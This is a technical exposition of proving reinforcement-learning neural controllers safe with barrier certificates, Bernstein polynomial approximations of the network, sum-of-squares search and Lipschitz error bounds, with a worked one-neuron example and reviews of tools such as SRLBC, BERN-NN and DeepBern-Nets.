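# Proving reinforcement-learning controllers safe with barrier certificates, Bernstein polynomials and sum-of-squares optimisation

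## The controlled system, the safety question and the barrier certificate

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself to increase its rewards. In control engineering the program is usually a neural network that takes the state of a physical system, such as the position and speed of a vehicle, and returns a control input, such as a motor force. Training improves the network on the runs that occur during training but guarantees nothing about other runs. Safety verification tries to supply that guarantee by mathematical proof. One of its standard tools is the barrier certificate, a function of the state whose zero level set no run can cross towards the unsafe states. *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates* (Prajna and Jadbabaie, 2004) introduced the idea to safety verification. It dealt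 with systems without neural networks, and researchers extended the method to trained controllers more than a decade later.

### The closed loop

The network's weights change during training but stay fixed afterwards, so the trained controller is an ordinary function u = k(x) that always gives the same input u for the same state x. *An Iterative Scheme of Safe Reinforcement Learning for Nonlinear Systems via Barrier Certificate Generation* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) presents the tool SRLBC, the central published instance of the method described here. SRLBC trains one network to choose inputs and another to evaluate those choices, and keeps only the first as the controller. A proof about k doesn't depend on how the rewards shaped it. If the controller keeps learning in operation, however, every update produces a new function, which the proof does not cover.

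The physical system follows a differential equation ẋ = f(x, u), where x is a list of n numbers and ẋ is its rate of change. Putting the controller in place of u gives the closed loop

ẋ = f(x, k(x)).

Yang and colleagues assume that f and k are locally Lipschitz, meaning that near any state, the output changes by at most a constant times the change in the input. This assumption ensures that exactly one run starts from each state, and networks built from the usual smooth S-shaped functions satisfy it.

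Three sets define the safety problem for the closed loop. The initial set Θ contains the states in which a run may start. The domain Ψ is the region in which the model and the proof apply. The unsafe set Xu contains the states that must never occur, such as those in which a vehicle touches a wall. All three sets are described by polynomial inequalities. For example, 1 − x₁² − x₂² ≥ 0 describes a disc of radius 1. The closed loop is safe if no run that starts in Θ and stays in Ψ up to time T is in Xu at time T, however large T is. This definition does not cover what a run does after leaving Ψ.

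A system with one state and a network with one neuron is small enough to work through by hand:

ẋ = x + u, with k(x) = −2 tanh(2x).

The function tanh is S-shaped and rises from −1 to 1. The weights in this example are chosen by hand, not trained. The domain is Ψ = [−1, 1], the initial set is Θ = [−0.5, 0.5], and the unsafe states are those with 0.9 ≤ |x| ≤ 1. Without a controller the state grows exponentially, and a run from 0.5 reaches 0.9 after ln 1.8 ≈ 0.59 units of time. The controller must counteract this growth strongly enough to keep the state out of the unsafe set.

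### What simulation leaves open

Simulating the closed loop from a thousand points of Θ without finding an unsafe run does not prove the system safe, because Θ contains infinitely many points and the runs from the rest remain unexamined. Prajna (2005), in *Optimization-Based Methods for Nonlinear and Hybrid Systems Verification*, makes this objection in general terms and adds that uncertainty in the system creates further cases. Even from a single starting point, an unknown disturbance may follow infinitely many courses.

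Unlimited time causes a separate difficulty, as one of Prajna's examples shows. The system is ẋ₁ = x₂, ẋ₂ = −x₁ + x₁³/3 − x₂, and runs start in a disc of radius 0.5 around (1.5, 0). The disc contains an unstable equilibrium at (√3, 0). A run that starts exactly there never moves, and runs that start very near it can stay nearby for arbitrarily long before they leave. Whatever stopping time the engineer picks, some runs will have barely moved by then, so even an exact computation of all states reachable up to that time would not settle whether the system is safe for all time. Prajna proves that it is, using a single polynomial of degree four.

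### The barrier theorem

The proof works by watching one number along each run in place of the whole state. Let B be a differentiable function of the state. Along a run x(t), the chain rule gives the rate of change of B(x(t)) as the Lie derivative

L_f B(x) = ∂B/∂x₁ · f₁ + … + ∂B/∂xₙ · fₙ,

where f₁ to fₙ are the components of f(x, k(x)). Anyone can evaluate this expression at a given state without solving the differential equation. In the form that Yang and colleagues use, B is a barrier certificate if

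- B(x) ≥ 0 for every x in Θ;
- B(x) < 0 for every x in Xu;
- L_f B(x) > 0 for every x in Ψ at which B(x) = 0.

If such a B exists, the closed loop is safe.

To prove it, suppose that some run starts in Θ, stays in Ψ and is in Xu at time T. Write b(t) = B(x(t)). Then b(0) ≥ 0 and b(T) < 0, and because b is continuous, it equals zero at some time before T. Let s be the last such time, so that b is negative after s and up to T. Then for small h > 0 the quotient (b(s + h) − b(s))/h is negative, so its limit, the derivative of b at s, is at most zero. But B(x(s)) = 0 and x(s) lies in Ψ, so the last condition makes this derivative positive. This is a contradiction, so no such run exists.

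The argument does not depend on the size of T or on where in Θ the run started, so a single function covers infinitely many runs of unlimited length.

For the one-neuron example, B(x) = 0.6 − x² is a barrier certificate. On Θ we have x² ≤ 0.25, so B is at least 0.35. On the unsafe set x² ≥ 0.81, so B is at most −0.21. B is zero only at x = ±√0.6, or about ±0.775. At x = 0.775 the network's output is −2 tanh(1.55) ≈ −1.83, and the closed-loop system has ẋ ≈ 0.775 − 1.83 ≈ −1.05, so the state moves back towards the origin. The Lie derivative of B is −2xẋ ≈ 1.63, which is positive. By symmetry the same holds at x = −0.775. Checking the network at these two points is therefore enough to prove the example safe.

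The same proof shows that any start with |x| ≤ 0.775 is safe, even outside Θ, because B is nonnegative there too. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates*, by Ren, Xue and colleagues, defines a barrier certificate through the set where B ≥ 0. This set must contain Θ and be disjoint from Xu, and no run that enters it may leave.

Dai, Gan and colleagues (2013) stress in *Barrier Certificates Revisited* that a system may still be safe when a search finds no certificate. Prajna proves the converse of the theorem, that every safe system has a barrier certificate, under certain technical conditions. But that certificate need not be a low-degree polynomial, so a practical search, which covers only functions of some fixed form, may miss it.

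### An unknown disturbance, and a faulty inequality

Prajna and Jadbabaie stated their theorem for a system ẋ = f(x, d) in which d is a disturbance. All that one knows about d is that its values lie in a set D; it may vary arbitrarily fast. They also used the opposite sign, with B at most zero at the start and positive on the unsafe set. In the notation used here their conditions are

- B(x) ≤ 0 for every x in Θ;
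- B(x) > 0 for every x in Xu;
- ∇B(x) · f(x, d) ≤ 0 for every d in D and every x in Ψ at which B(x) = 0.

Here ∇B is the gradient of B, the list of its partial derivatives. Replacing B by −B turns these conditions into the earlier ones, except that the derivative must have the right sign for every possible value of d, and the inequality is not strict.

The disturbance d makes the theorem useful for neural networks. If a polynomial lies within μ of the network's output, the approximation error can be treated as d, with D = [−μ, μ]. The true error is a fixed function of the state, so a proof that holds for every signal in D covers more than it has to. The one-neuron certificate tolerates a fairly large error. At x = ±0.775, where B = 0, the state moves inwards at about 1.05, so B = 0.6 − x² remains a certificate for ẋ = x + k(x) + d whenever |d| ≤ 1.

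The missing strictness, however, is an error, as an example of Prajna's shows, here with the intervals cut to finite length. The system is ẋ = 1, with initial set [−2, −1], unsafe set [1, 2] and B(x) = x³. B is negative on the initial set and positive on the unsafe set, as the 2004 sign convention requires. It vanishes only at x = 0, where its rate of change is 3x² · 1 = 0, so the non-strict inequality holds. Yet the state moves to the right at speed 1, so a run from −1 reaches the unsafe set after two units of time and a run from −2 after three. Every run therefore becomes unsafe, although every condition of the theorem holds.

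The function x³ has zero slope at x = 0, and a zero rate of change at a single instant does not stop B from passing through zero. The original proof goes wrong where it infers from the inequality that B cannot become positive. Prajna's thesis, a year later, uses the strict inequality, which x³ does not satisfy. It also allows the non-strict inequality if the gradient of B is nonzero wherever B = 0, f is locally Lipschitz, and the domain is an open set. Without the Lipschitz requirement, the other conditions are not enough. For ẋ = x^(1/3) started at 0, the function B(x) = x has gradient 1 everywhere and passes the non-strict test, but the run x(t) = (2t/3)^(3/2) leaves 0 and grows without limit.

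Sogokon, Ghorbal and colleagues pointed out in *Vector Barrier Certificates and Comparison Systems* (2018) that the non-strict condition is unsound in degenerate cases and that a later survey of verification techniques had copied it. *Verification of Quantum Systems using Barrier Certificates* (2023) still repeats it when describing the alternatives to its own, sound condition. Certificates as flat as x³ at their zero level are rare in practice, so most published results are probably unaffected. But a proof method cannot rely on such cases being rare, and using the strict inequality takes almost no extra effort.

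### At the zero level or everywhere

Prajna and Jadbabaie also give a simpler condition, which requires L_f B(x) ≥ 0 at every x in Ψ, not only where B = 0. Then B never decreases along a run, so a run that starts with B ≥ 0 cannot reach a state with B < 0. The non-strict inequality is enough here.

This version makes certificates easier to compute. For a fixed closed loop, each of its conditions is linear in B, so if B₁ and B₂ are certificates, then so is αB₁ + (1 − α)B₂ for any α between 0 and 1. The certificates therefore form a convex set, which convex optimisation can search without getting stuck in a solution that is only locally best. If the derivative condition is imposed only where B = 0, the set need not be convex, because the states where the condition must hold depend on B. A mixture of two certificates can be zero at states where neither B₁ nor B₂ is zero, and neither had to satisfy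 the condition there.

Fewer functions pass the convex whole-domain test than the zero-level test. Without a disturbance, the one-neuron certificate B = 0.6 − x² passes both, because L_f B = 2x(2 tanh(2x) − x) is nonnegative on all of [−1, 1]. With a disturbance |d| ≤ δ, for any δ > 0, no polynomial passes the whole-domain test. Where |x| < δ/3, the closed loop moves more slowly than δ, so the disturbance can drive the state in either direction. A polynomial B that passes the test may not decrease in either direction, so its slope must be zero throughout that interval. A polynomial that is constant on an interval is constant everywhere, and a constant cannot be nonnegative on Θ and negative on Xu. Yet 0.6 − x² passes the zero-level test for disturbances up to 1. With several state variables, an error in the control input pushes the state only in certain directions, which weakens the obstruction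 but does not remove it.

Prajna and Jadbabaie report a related effect in an example with three state variables and a controller that switches on and off. They began with the convex condition and a deliberately small disturbance, |d| ≤ 0.005. Then they alternated between improving B and an auxiliary polynomial that relaxes the condition away from B = 0. The proof covered |d| ≤ 0.625 after the second round and the target, |d| ≤ 1, after the third. This 200-fold increase overstates the gap between the two conditions, because 0.005 was a starting value and the convex condition could have handled more. The alternation is also not guaranteed to find the best certificate.

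Between these two lies the exponential condition, which Dai and colleagues credit to Kong and co-workers. In the sign convention used here it reads

L_f B(x) ≥ λB(x) for every x in Ψ,

with a number λ fixed in advance. It implies that B(x(t)) is at least B(x(0)) · e^(λt), which is never negative if the run starts in Θ. A negative λ allows B to fall while it is large, as long as the fall slows down near zero. For fixed λ the certificates again form a convex set. In the one-neuron example λ = −1 is already enough to rescue 0.6 − x²: for |d| ≤ 0.5 the difference L_f B − λB stays above 0.45 throughout [−1, 1]. *Permissive Barrier Certificates for Safe Stabilization Using Sum-of-squares* (2018) compares the whole-domain condition with a relaxation of this kind, one that lets the certificate decrease inside the safe region, and finds that the relaxed version certifies a much larger area. Dai and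 colleagues go further and replace λB by a nonlinear function of B. This admits still more certificates, but according to Sogokon and colleagues it gives up convexity.

### From one neuron to a deep network

The direct check of the one-neuron example was easy because B vanished at only two points. With two state variables, B vanishes on a curve, with three on a surface, and with n on a set of dimension n − 1. The inequality has to hold at every point of that set. Sampling does not prove this, and the number of samples quickly becomes too large to compute. At 200 grid values per variable, a nine-dimensional box has about 5 × 10²⁰ grid points. SRLBC's larger controllers have five hidden layers of 30 neurons each, so L_f B contains S-shaped functions nested five deep, multiplied by the gradient of B and mixed with the system's nonlinear terms.

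One could give the inequality to a solver that reasons exactly about real numbers, but for tanh and sigmoid networks there may be no algorithm that always decides such questions. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) proves that such an algorithm exists if and only if there is an algorithm that can settle every statement about real numbers involving the exponential function. Whether there is one is a problem posed by Tarski, which was still open when the paper appeared. Allowing a small error makes the verification question decidable but NP-complete, and nobody knows an algorithm that solves an NP-complete problem quickly in every case. These are worst-case results, and a particular network may well be easy to verify.

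Networks of ReLU neurons, which output max(0, z), avoid the exponential function because they are linear on each of finitely many regions. The number of regions can be very large, but only those that meet the zero level set matter. Ren and colleagues cite a general upper bound of 2ⁿ regions for n neurons, or about 10⁴⁵ for 150 neurons.

*Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) describes exact solvers as a bottleneck that limits both the size of the network and the number of state variables. The network there is the barrier function rather than the controller, but in both cases the inequality to be checked combines a network with the system's dynamics in much the same way. Vertovec and colleagues address the bottleneck by bounding the network and its gradient above and below with linear functions on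 many small regions.

SRLBC instead removes the network from the inequality before searching for B. It evaluates the trained controller k on a regular grid and uses the values to build a Bernstein polynomial k̃ that approximates k over all of Ψ. A bound on how fast k(x) can change with x gives a μ such that k(x) is within μ of k̃(x) everywhere in Ψ. The closed loop then becomes ẋ = f(x, k̃(x) + ε), where ε is an unknown disturbance between −μ and μ. If f is a polynomial, so is the whole right-hand side, and SRLBC can then use sum-of-squares optimisation to search for a polynomial B that meets the barrier conditions for every such ε. Since the true gap k(x) − k̃(x) is one of the allowed disturbances, a valid B also proves the original network safe. The solver works with rounded numbers, so its answer needs an exact check before it counts as a proof. If the certified starting region does not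 cover Θ, SRLBC adjusts B, uses it in the reward and retrains the controller.

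## Replacing the network by a Bernstein polynomial

A sum-of-squares solver shows that a polynomial is never negative by matching coefficients to write it as a sum of squared polynomials. This method can't be applied directly to the barrier condition on ∇B(x) · f(x, k(x)) when k is a network of tanh or sigmoid neurons, because such a function has no finite list of coefficients. SRLBC therefore replaces k with the polynomial k̃, with the aim of making the error bound μ as small as possible. If the controller has several outputs, Yang and colleagues approximate each one separately.

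The approximation has to vary with the state, so a constant polynomial would be useless here. In the one-neuron example, the network's output lies between −1.93 and 1.93, so k̃ = 0 with μ = 1.93 is a valid choice. The closed loop then becomes ẋ = x + ε, and a constant disturbance of 1.93 drives the state from 0.5 to 0.9 in 0.15 units of time, so no certificate exists. The controller is safe because it pushes left when the state is on the right, and a constant does not capture this. Huang, Fan and colleagues (2019) raise the same objection in *ReachNN* to methods that reduce a network to an interval of possible outputs.

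### The construction

A Bernstein polynomial is a weighted average of a function's values on a regular grid. For a function f on [0, 1] and a degree d, it is

P(t) = Σ f(c/d) · (d choose c) · t^c · (1 − t)^(d−c), summed over c = 0, …, d.

The factor after f(c/d) is the probability of exactly c heads in d tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability t. These weights are never negative and sum to 1, and the largest are at grid points near t.

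With n variables, each variable has its own degree dⱼ and its own coin, and the weights multiply:

P(t) = Σ f(c₁/d₁, …, cₙ/dₙ) · ∏ⱼ (dⱼ choose cⱼ) · tⱼ^cⱼ · (1 − tⱼ)^(dⱼ−cⱼ).

The sum runs over all grid points, with each cⱼ going from 0 to dⱼ.

Both formulas apply to the unit cube, but a controller's states lie in some other box, say lⱼ ≤ xⱼ ≤ uⱼ. The substitution tⱼ = (xⱼ − lⱼ)/(uⱼ − lⱼ) maps this box onto the cube, and substituting it into P gives a polynomial in x of the same degree. If Ψ is not a box, SRLBC first encloses it in one. This is sound but can waste grid points. A nine-dimensional ball fills only 0.6% of the smallest box around it, so most of the grid may lie outside Ψ, where the proof does not apply and the network received little training.

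For the one-neuron example, Ψ = [−1, 1] and t = (x + 1)/2. At degree 3 the grid points are −1, −1/3, 1/3 and 1, where k(x) = −2 tanh(2x) takes the values 1.928, 1.166, −1.166 and −1.928. The formula gives

k̃(x) = [1.928(1 − x)³ + 3 · 1.166(1 + x)(1 − x)² − 3 · 1.166(1 + x)²(1 − x) − 1.928(1 + x)³]/8,

and multiplying out leaves

k̃(x) = −2.320x + 0.392x³.

This cubic agrees with the network at −1, 0 and 1. Its largest error is about 0.43, at x ≈ ±0.42, where the network pushes harder towards the origin than the cubic does. The certificate B = 0.6 − x² remains valid with an error of that size because at its zero level, x ≈ ±0.775, the loop with k̃ in place of k moves inwards at about 0.84, which a disturbance of 0.43 cannot reverse. A plot is enough to find the error when there is one variable, but μ needs a proof when the network has many inputs.

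### What the averaging preserves

The coin also shows why the method works for every continuous function. In d tosses, the proportion of heads has mean t and standard deviation √(t(1 − t)/d). As d grows, nearly all the weight falls on grid points close to t, where a continuous f has values close to f(t). This argument doesn't use derivatives, so it covers ReLU networks, which have kinks, as well as smooth networks and networks that mix several kinds of neuron.

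The polynomial is also no steeper than the function. In one variable its derivative is

P′(t) = Σ d · [f((c+1)/d) − f(c/d)] · (d−1 choose c) · t^c · (1 − t)^(d−1−c), summed over c = 0, …, d − 1.

If L is a Lipschitz constant of f, each bracket is at most L/d in size, so the derivative is an average of numbers no larger than L in size. With several variables, the same argument applies to each variable separately. A Lipschitz constant for the network in a given variable is therefore also one for k̃, which helps in proving a bound on the gap between the network and k̃.

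Because the weights are nonnegative and add up to 1, P(t) lies between the smallest and the largest coefficient. The coefficients of k̃ are the network's outputs at the grid points, so k̃ never gives a stronger input than the strongest one the network gives at those points.

This enclosure works for any polynomial, because every polynomial can be written exactly in the Bernstein basis. *DeepBern-Nets* (Khedr and Shoukry, 2023) gives the example of x³ + x² − x + 1 on [0, 1], which has the coefficients 1, 2/3, 2/3 and 2. Its values therefore lie between 2/3 and 2, and its true minimum is 0.815. On the smaller interval [0.6, 0.8], the new coefficients give the exact range, 0.976 to 1.352. Such bounds can replace sum-of-squares proofs in some certificate searches.

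The coefficients in this test must come from an exact change of basis, because sampling can miss a polynomial's minimum. For example, the smallest value of x² − x at 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 is about −0.222, but the polynomial falls to −0.25 at 1/2. Similarly, a network's outputs on a grid bound the Bernstein polynomial k̃ but not the network, which can exceed those bounds between grid points.

### Slow convergence and large grids

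The averaging that keeps k̃ well behaved also flattens it. In the example, the network has slope −4 at the origin, while the cubic has slope only −2.32. Bernstein approximation reproduces straight lines exactly, so the error comes from curvature. It shrinks slowly as the degree rises, and doubling the degree to 6 reduces the largest error only from 0.43 to 0.29. For a smooth k on [−1, 1] and a large degree d, the error at x is approximately (1 − x²)k″(x)/(2d). In the example this peaks at about 2.8/d, so an error of 0.01 requires a degree of about 280. If only a Lipschitz constant of k is known, the guaranteed error falls only as 1/√d, so halving it requires four times the degree.

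The grid has ∏(dⱼ + 1) points, and each needs one evaluation of the network. Degree 3 in each of nine variables takes 4⁹ = 262,144 evaluations. That is little work for a small network on modern hardware, but degree 10 would take 2.4 billion. If the controller is nearly linear in seven of the variables, using degree 1 for those and degree 3 for the other two reduces the count to 2,048.

The size of the resulting polynomial is usually the tighter limit. Degree 3 in each of nine variables allows the term x₁³x₂³ · · · x₉³, which has total degree 27. The controller's degree passes directly into the barrier condition. If the input enters as f(x, u) = a(x) + b(x)u, the Lie derivative of B has degree at most

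deg B − 1 + max(deg a, deg b + deg k̃).

In the one-neuron example with B = 0.6 − x², this degree is 4 for a cubic k̃ and 2 for a linear one. If the dynamics also contain u², the degree of k̃ counts twice.

A sum-of-squares search represents a polynomial of degree 2m by a matrix with one row for each monomial of degree up to m. For example, a system might have nine state variables, with B quadratic, b constant and a of degree at most 3. If k̃ has total degree 3, the Lie derivative has total degree 4 and the matrix has 55 rows. If k̃ is a full Bernstein polynomial of degree 3 in each variable, exponents in the Lie derivative reach 4 in every variable and the matrix may have 3⁹ = 19,683 rows, or about 194 million distinct entries. Dropping the high-degree terms of k̃ makes the matrix smaller, but μ must then include their largest possible size.

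### Other ways to choose the polynomial

Nothing in the barrier argument requires a Bernstein polynomial. Any polynomial will do if it comes with a proven μ, and for the one-neuron network most other standard choices of a cubic are more accurate:

| Cubic | Formula | Largest error on [−1, 1] |
|---|---|---|
| Bernstein | −2.320x + 0.392x³ | 0.43 |
| Through the same four values | −3.693x + 1.765x³ | 0.21 |
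| Least squares | −3.466x + 1.691x³ | 0.15 |
| Minimax | −3.433x + 1.596x³ | 0.09 |
| Taylor at 0 | −4x + 5.333x³ | 3.26 |

The minimax cubic is the cubic whose largest error is smallest. The Bernstein cubic's largest error is nearly five times as large, so using the minimax cubic would leave the certificate search with a much smaller disturbance to allow for, in a problem of the same size. In several variables the exact minimax polynomial is hard to compute, but a linear program can minimise the largest error over a finite set of sample points. Least squares needs only linear algebra, but it minimises the average squared error rather than the largest error, and in the example its largest errors are at the ends of the interval.

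Both kinds of fit can use total degree in place of a separate degree for each variable. A polynomial of total degree 3 in nine variables has 220 coefficients, compared with 262,144 for the full Bernstein grid. For a certificate search, this reduction may matter more than the accuracy. But a fit has no ready-made error formula, and small errors at the sample points do not bound the error between them, so μ needs a separate proof or a statistical argument that holds only with high probability. A polynomial forced through equally spaced values can also swing far outside their range as the degree rises, which a Bernstein polynomial cannot do. If there is a reliable way to prove μ for an arbitrary polynomial, a low-degree fit looks like the better choice for most barrier problems.

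The Taylor cubic does badly because it uses only the derivatives at one point. A higher degree would not help, since the Taylor series of tanh(2x) around 0 converges only for |x| < π/4 ≈ 0.785, and Ψ extends to 1. Taylor models, which combine a Taylor polynomial with an interval for the remainder, suit tools that follow a small set of states over short time steps. Huang and colleagues reject them for the network itself because ReLU has no derivative at its kink. They add that no theoretical error bound exists, but this is too strong for smooth networks, where Taylor's theorem gives one if the next derivative has a known bound. *BERN-NN* (Fatnassi and Yamamoto, 2022) describes the method of another tool, POLAR, as a Taylor model with a Bernstein error correction. POLAR also works on small sets of reachable states, whereas a barrier certificate normally needs a controller bound over all of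 Ψ at once.

Splitting Ψ into pieces recovers some of the accuracy of small sets. Cutting the one-neuron domain at 0 and giving each half its own Bernstein cubic reduces the largest error from 0.43 to 0.20. The two cubics meet at 0 because a Bernstein polynomial always matches the function at the ends of its interval. The degree of the barrier condition stays the same, but a single B must now satisfy the condition on every piece, using that piece's polynomial. Halving the range of each of nine variables produces 2⁹ = 512 pieces. Only the pieces that B's zero level passes through matter, but they can't be identified before B is found. Splitting therefore helps mainly when there are few state variables or when the controller bends sharply in only one or two of them.

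### Bounding the network layer by layer

Sampling on a grid treats the network as a black box, whereas BERN-NN uses the network's weights to build one polynomial below the output and another above it. It handles ReLU networks and starts from a single neuron, max(0, z), whose input z lies in a known interval containing 0. The Bernstein polynomial of this function never falls below it, because the polynomial's value at z is a weighted average of ReLU values at points with mean z, and for a convex function like ReLU this average is at least the value at z. The gap is largest at z = 0, where ReLU is 0, so subtracting the polynomial's value at 0 from the whole polynomial gives a lower bound.

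The tool then substitutes the bounds for one layer into the next, swapping upper and lower bounds wherever a weight is negative. At each neuron, the smallest and largest Bernstein coefficients give the input interval for the next approximation. *BERN-NN* defines these coefficients by the sampling formula, which can produce an interval that misses part of the polynomial's range, as x² − x shows. A worked example in the successor paper uses the exact coefficients, so the mistake is probably only in the text.

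Fatnassi and Yamamoto argue for curved bounds by comparing areas for ReLU on [−6, 10]. They report an area of 37.5 between the quadratic bounds, 28.1 at degree 3 and 16.9 at degree 8, against 80 for the usual triangle. But 80 is the area between the triangle's upper line and zero. The triangle itself, with corners (−6, 0), (0, 0) and (10, 10), has area 30, which is smaller than the quadratic region and only slightly larger than the cubic one. Low-degree curves therefore have a much smaller advantage for a single neuron than the comparison suggests.

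Measurements on whole networks are better evidence. BERN-NN gave the tightest bounds on five of six benchmark controllers with two to four inputs, measured by the volume between the bounds relative to the input box. Alpha-CROWN, a leading tool that bounds networks with linear functions, was tightest on the other. POLAR was faster than BERN-NN on all six, but its volumes were 5 to 23 times larger. On the widest controller, which has two layers of 100 neurons, BERN-NN took 42 seconds and alpha-CROWN took 4 seconds.

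BERN-NN's bounds help a certificate search because their error proof comes with the construction and needs no Lipschitz constant. The gap between the two polynomials may also vary with the state, so the allowed disturbance can be small where the bounds are tight. The difficulty is again the degree of the bounds, which is d^h in each variable for a network with h hidden layers and neuron approximations of degree d. Quadratic approximations in a network with five hidden layers, the depth of SRLBC's larger controllers, already give degree 32. BERN-NN can replace its polynomials by linear ones every few layers, which stops the growth but loosens the bounds.

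*BERN-NN-IBF*, by Fatnassi, Feeney and colleagues, reduces the memory use of the original tool, BERN-NN. BERN-NN stores all coefficients in one array with as many dimensions as the network has inputs. BERN-NN-IBF stores each term as a short list per variable, so memory grows linearly with the number of inputs as long as the number of terms stays moderate. On random networks with a limit of 10 gigabytes, BERN-NN ran out of memory at 6 inputs and BERN-NN-IBF reached 25. With 20 gigabytes, the figures were 8 and 47. BERN-NN-IBF also ran on average five times faster than alpha-CROWN on random networks. In the paper's results for six control benchmarks, BERN-NN-IBF gave the tightest bounds on three, alpha-CROWN on two and BERN-NN on one, although Fatnassi and colleagues write that BERN-NN-IBF was always the most accurate. The new storage method does not reduce the polynomial's degree, so a network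 that BERN-NN-IBF can bound may still be far too large for a sum-of-squares search.

### Networks that are already polynomials

Training a DeepBern-Net also avoids the approximation error. Each neuron in this kind of network applies a Bernstein polynomial instead of tanh or ReLU, and training adjusts the polynomial's coefficients along with the weights. Khedr and Shoukry compute an input interval for every neuron at each training step, using the enclosure property to pass bounds from layer to layer. This adds between 0.2 and 5 times the ordinary training time. After training, the smallest and largest coefficients immediately bound each neuron's output, and subdivision tightens the bounds for a smaller set of inputs.

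The main tests used image classifiers and measured certified accuracy, the share of test images whose class provably stays the same under every perturbation up to a given size. Ordinary interval bounds certified 0% in every case. The Bernstein bounds certified 88.7% for a handwritten-digit network with 190,426 parameters. An attack on that network showed that no method could certify more than 96.0%. On harder colour images, a network with 1.2 million parameters reached 14.7% out of a possible 36.7% at the larger of two perturbation sizes. The Bernstein bounds are fast to compute but can still be loose. Khedr and Shoukry also trained controllers for a quadrotor model with six state variables. Over six steps, the reachable sets computed for the Bernstein controllers were closer to the sampled reachable sets than those CROWN and alpha-CROWN computed for matching ReLU controllers.

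A barrier search could use a controller with Bernstein activations without approximating it. *Exponential Approximation Rates and Parameter Efficiency of Learnable Bernstein Activations* (Albool, Gamal El-Din and colleagues, 2026) proves that a network of L layers with activations of degree n is a polynomial of total degree at most n^L, provided every neuron's input stays in its interval. In that case k̃ = k and μ = 0. With one hidden layer of cubic neurons, the controller is a cubic polynomial in the state, however many neurons it has, which limits the control laws it can represent. With five such layers the degree can reach 243, which is too high for an exact sum-of-squares treatment even with only a few variables.

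Albool and colleagues argue that Bernstein networks can be much smaller than ReLU networks of the same quality. In one particle-physics task, a Bernstein network with 2,226 parameters outperformed a ReLU network with 9.8 million. The large-scale experiments concern classification, but if the result carried over to control, shallow polynomial controllers might suffice more often than the example of a single cubic suggests. The theoretical error rate, which improves exponentially with depth, assumes that the network can represent the best polynomial of degree n^L, which a network of limited width generally cannot do.

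*BernBRS* (Albool and Shoukry, 2026) avoids the growth in degree by enclosing each Bernstein neuron between two parallel lines, with offsets computed from its coefficients. The tool works backwards from a chosen set of outputs to the inputs that lead to it. It returns an inner set, in which every input provably leads to those outputs, and an outer set, which contains all such inputs. On image classifiers with up to 2.3 million parameters, each run took at most 176 seconds. A comparable method based on CROWN returned an empty inner set in all 108 runs. BernBRS did better, but its inner set shrank when the width grew from 100 to 500 neurons, from 43–65% to 37–48% of the true volume for one type of network and from 16–70% to 2–14% for another.

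In one test, a Bernstein network with 128 neurons controlled HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot with 17 state variables. The robot fell in 8 of 50 runs. For five of these falls, Albool and Shoukry computed which states up to 20 steps (one second) earlier lead to a fall. The guarantee holds for a linearised model of the robot, not the simulator, and only for a fixed number of steps, whereas a barrier certificate covers runs of any length.

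All of this requires a Bernstein network from the start. If the controller already exists, an engineer can train a Bernstein network to imitate it, and *Bern2Edge* (2026) similarly uses Bernstein networks to compress larger ones. A proof about the imitation applies to the original only if someone also bounds the difference between them over the whole domain. The same problem arises in BernBRS, which makes a Bernstein copy of a small language model's last block. It certified 6,320 of 6,321 word substitutions for the copy, and the original model kept its answer on all 6,321. The check on the original covers only a finite list of words, and Albool and Shoukry claim no guarantee for that model.

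## Bounding the error between network and polynomial

The barrier proof covers the original network only if the gap |k(x) − k̃(x)| is at most μ at every state x in Ψ. Where the gap is larger, the true closed loop lies outside the family of systems for which the solver checked the barrier condition, and a run may cross the zero level of B there. Only the gap on that level matters for safety, but SRLBC has to fix μ before it searches for B, so the bound must hold throughout Ψ.

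### Why samples are not enough

The largest error found at sampled points is only a lower bound on the true maximum, but the proof needs an upper bound. For example, the one-neuron network and its Bernstein cubic agree at −1, 0 and 1, so sampling only those points gives an error of zero, although the true maximum is 0.43.

More samples would soon reveal the error in this example, but a network can hide a spike between the points of any grid. Suppose the controller had two more neurons, which add

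tanh(1000(x − 0.775) + 1) − tanh(1000(x − 0.775) − 1)

to its output. This is a bump of height 1.52 at x = 0.775 that has almost vanished 0.005 away on either side, so a grid with spacing 0.01 can miss it. At the top of the bump the state moves outwards at about 0.47 instead of inwards at 1.05, and 0.6 − x² is no longer a certificate.

Sampled bounds also fail in practice. In *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows*, Kern, Manino and colleagues (2026) studied networks that compute on encrypted data. The encryption scheme cannot evaluate functions such as ReLU, so engineers replace each one with a polynomial that is accurate on a limited range, which they usually estimate from samples. Kern and colleagues searched for legitimate inputs that push values outside that range. On one image classifier, small changes ruined the output for up to 47% of ordinary images. Ordinary use would rarely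 produce such inputs, but a safety proof has to cover them.

If a network has only one input, a computer can check every floating-point value in a given range. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) evaluates the error of a small network at every 32-bit floating-point number between −2 and 3. The interval [−1, 1] contains about 2.1 billion such numbers, which is few enough to check, but two inputs give 4.5 × 10¹⁸ combinations, which is too many. With more than one input, a proof therefore needs a limit on how much the network's output can change between samples, and ReachNN and SRLBC both use a Lipschitz constant for this.

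### A Lipschitz constant, layer by layer

If the network k has Lipschitz constant L on Ψ, then |k(x) − k(y)| ≤ L‖x − y‖ for all x and y in Ψ, where ‖x − y‖ is the Euclidean distance. To rise by h and fall back between two samples a distance s apart, k would need a slope of at least 2h/s. Its slope cannot exceed L, so a spike between the two samples can be at most Ls/2 high.

Each layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W, adds a constant vector and applies the activation function to each component. The matrix stretches the difference between two inputs by at most its norm ‖W‖. The functions tanh and ReLU have slope at most 1 and the sigmoid at most 1/4, so a layer has Lipschitz constant ‖W‖, or ‖W‖/4 for a sigmoid layer. Multiplying the constants of all layers gives a Lipschitz constant L for the network. In the one-neuron example the weights are 2 and −2, so L = 2 · 1 · 2 = 4. This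 is the smallest possible L, because the network has slope −4 at the origin.

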